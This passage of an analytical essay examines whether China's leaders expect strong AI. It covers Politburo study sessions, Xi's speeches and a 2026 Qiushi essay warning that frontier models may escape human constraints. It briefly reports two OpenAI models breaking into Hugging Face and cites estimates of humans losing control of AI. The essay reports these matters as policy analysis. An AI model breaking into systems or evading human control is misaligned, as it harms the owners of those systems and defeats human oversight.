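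The idea of monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI may have come from AI scientists, but these are also the usual stages in Chinese disaster management, and the country's 2007 law on emergencies follows a similar sequence. Xi's staff could have applied them to AI without the scientists' advice. Xue might be the source either way, because he has lectured at three study sessions, most recently in 2019 on emergency management.

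Xue is also linked to a better example of an expert's phrase that may have reached Xi. He was the lead author of a report that called AI safety a "global public good", meaning that everyone gains when someone reduces the danger. In April 2025 Xi called AI itself an "international public good" when talking about spreading its benefits. The contributor thinks Xi may have taken the phrase from Xue, but if so, he used it for a different purpose. So even proof that Gao had supplied a phrase to the leaders would not show that they meant the same thing by it as he did.

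### Has any leader spoken of a transition to strong AI?

Gao has claimed that the world is moving from weak to strong AI, but no similar claim is known to appear in a leader's speech or a published central document. Neither strong AI nor AGI appears in the reports of the two study sessions or in Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Their absence from the speech is better evidence than their absence from a readout, because Xinhua published the speech in full, while a readout is selective.

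Xi asked in Shanghai how people should get along with machines once machines "begin to think". He also said AI is moving from the "digital world" to the "physical world", presumably meaning into things like robots, vehicles and factories. This is a different transition from the one Gao described, since a machine could make it without being any more general than a chatbot.

The leaders came closest to Gao's language in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. A Politburo meeting on the economy called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能 and to its risks. The term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and the published summary doesn't define it. If the Politburo meant general-purpose AI, it may only have been asking for more systems like ChatGPT.

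The leaders may still expect strong AI and prefer not to say so. They have little reason to announce a forecast that could turn out wrong, and many party documents are secret. But no public statement by any of them supports attributing Gao's view to them.

### How outside analysts read the sessions

The ChinaTalk contributor calls the April 2025 session a "continuation of ambiguity" in the debate over whether China is racing towards AGI. Xi's stress on applications counts against the idea that he has one overriding technical goal. But he also wanted national planning of computing power and more data sharing, which the contributor thinks a push for general intelligence would probably involve. Hospitals and factories need both too, so these measures are poor evidence of a race to AGI.

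The contributor is more confident about risk, and likens Xi's chosen experts to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two deep learning pioneers who warn of catastrophe. The contributor doesn't liken them to Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are exaggerated. On this reading, the choice of lecturer is a clue to what Xi thinks. The contributor argues elsewhere in the article that the organisers want someone who will bring "exactly what Xi expects".

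The contributor's evidence about Gao is the AGI paper he co-signed in June 2021, which can't be why the organisers picked him in 2018 because it hadn't been written yet. His work on the AI plan is a simpler explanation. By the time they chose Zheng, he had called AI a double-edged sword and pointed out that technology had caused disasters before, but people who don't expect AI to escape human control could easily say the same.

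The lecturers also have different interests within AI. Gao backs large models as the main route to AGI. Zheng promotes "intuitive intelligence", which would help machines deal with an uncertain physical world, and has listed self-awareness and emotions among the field's great challenges. Xi has not publicly adopted either programme. Having lectured to the Politburo is not good evidence that its members share the lecturer's views, because the same reasoning would attribute Zheng's ideas to them as well as Gao's.

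The timing of the sessions suggests that the leaders were responding to events. Gao's session came about two and a half years after AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and Zheng's came nearly two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The contributor notes the similar gaps, but misdates the Go match to November. The contributor also considers the Chinese company DeepSeek the obvious reason for the 2025 session. If a session takes three months to prepare, the organisers would have started on Zheng's in January, just as DeepSeek was becoming famous.

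CSIS concludes more cautiously that the choice of topic can show which issues the leaders think are important. This is the safest reading. Two sessions on AI are good evidence that the leaders care about it, but the reason could as easily be jobs, weapons or trade as an expectation of strong AI.

### The warning in *Qiushi*

In November 2026 *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the party's theory journal, published a much stronger warning about AI. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

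The warning is one sentence in a long paragraph that also covers forged recordings of politicians, AI attacks on cities' water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. But Qing introduces it as the most alarming of these dangers, and the journal's editors evidently stood by the warning. On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website ran a shorter version of the essay that omits the proposed remedies but keeps the sentence about human survival word for word.

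*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. It also mentions that some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发, Qing's term for the intelligence explosion, as a looser "burst" of intelligence. That would weaken the link with recursive self-improvement, but the threat to survival is explicit either way.

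An essay in *Qiushi* is better evidence of what the party will tolerate or wants its officials to read than of what any one leader believes. The byline, Qing Yuan, gives no post or institution and may be a pen name. Even so, a journal this close to the leadership would be unlikely to print such a sentence if the leaders thought the idea absurd.

The language of risk in Gao's texts and the official ones has developed unevenly:

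| Text | Loss of control | Catastrophe or threat to survival | "Strong AI" or "AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi to the Politburo, October 2018 | AI should be "controllable" | no | no |
| AGI paper, Gao one of seven authors, June 2021 | yes | yes | yes |
| Gao's *People's Daily* essay, February 2025 | AI should be "controllable" | no | yes |
| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | AI should be "controllable" | no | no |
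| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | yes | no | no |
| Qing Yuan in *Qiushi*, November 2026 | yes | yes | no |

Only the 2021 paper discusses both strong AI and the danger. Gao's 2025 writing on strong AI leaves out the danger, which Qing wrote about in 2026 without mentioning strong AI. Gao could point to the paper as an early warning, but there is no sign that Qing drew on it, and by 2026 an intelligence explosion and machines with unwanted goals were common subjects in AI discussions worldwide.

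Recent events are a more likely source. On 24 July 2026, a week after Xi's Shanghai speech, *Qiushi*'s website published a commentary on the two OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face. In it, Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) retells Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the earth into paper clips and cites Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that people lose control of AI completely. Zhong also mentions LeCun's doubts, but concludes that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk. Zhong cites only Western experts and mentions AGI only in reporting a prediction by Elon Musk.

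Chinese officials also worry about dangers that Gao doesn't mention in his 2025 essay. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported that in September 2026 the minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a risk to the security of China's political regime. A party leader might want humans to control AI partly so that the party can control it. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) adds that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks that researchers at Anthropic were warning about.

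Qing's remedies are much closer to Gao's views than Qing's warning is. Like Gao, Qing wants agile governance, room for industry to experiment, and technology that detects the risks of other technology, all of which were official policy before Gao wrote about them. Qing doesn't ask anyone to slow down, and suggests that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, because they don't yet trust one another enough for the harder ones. This is a slow way to deal with a threat to human survival, so whoever approved the essay probably doesn't expect that threat soon.
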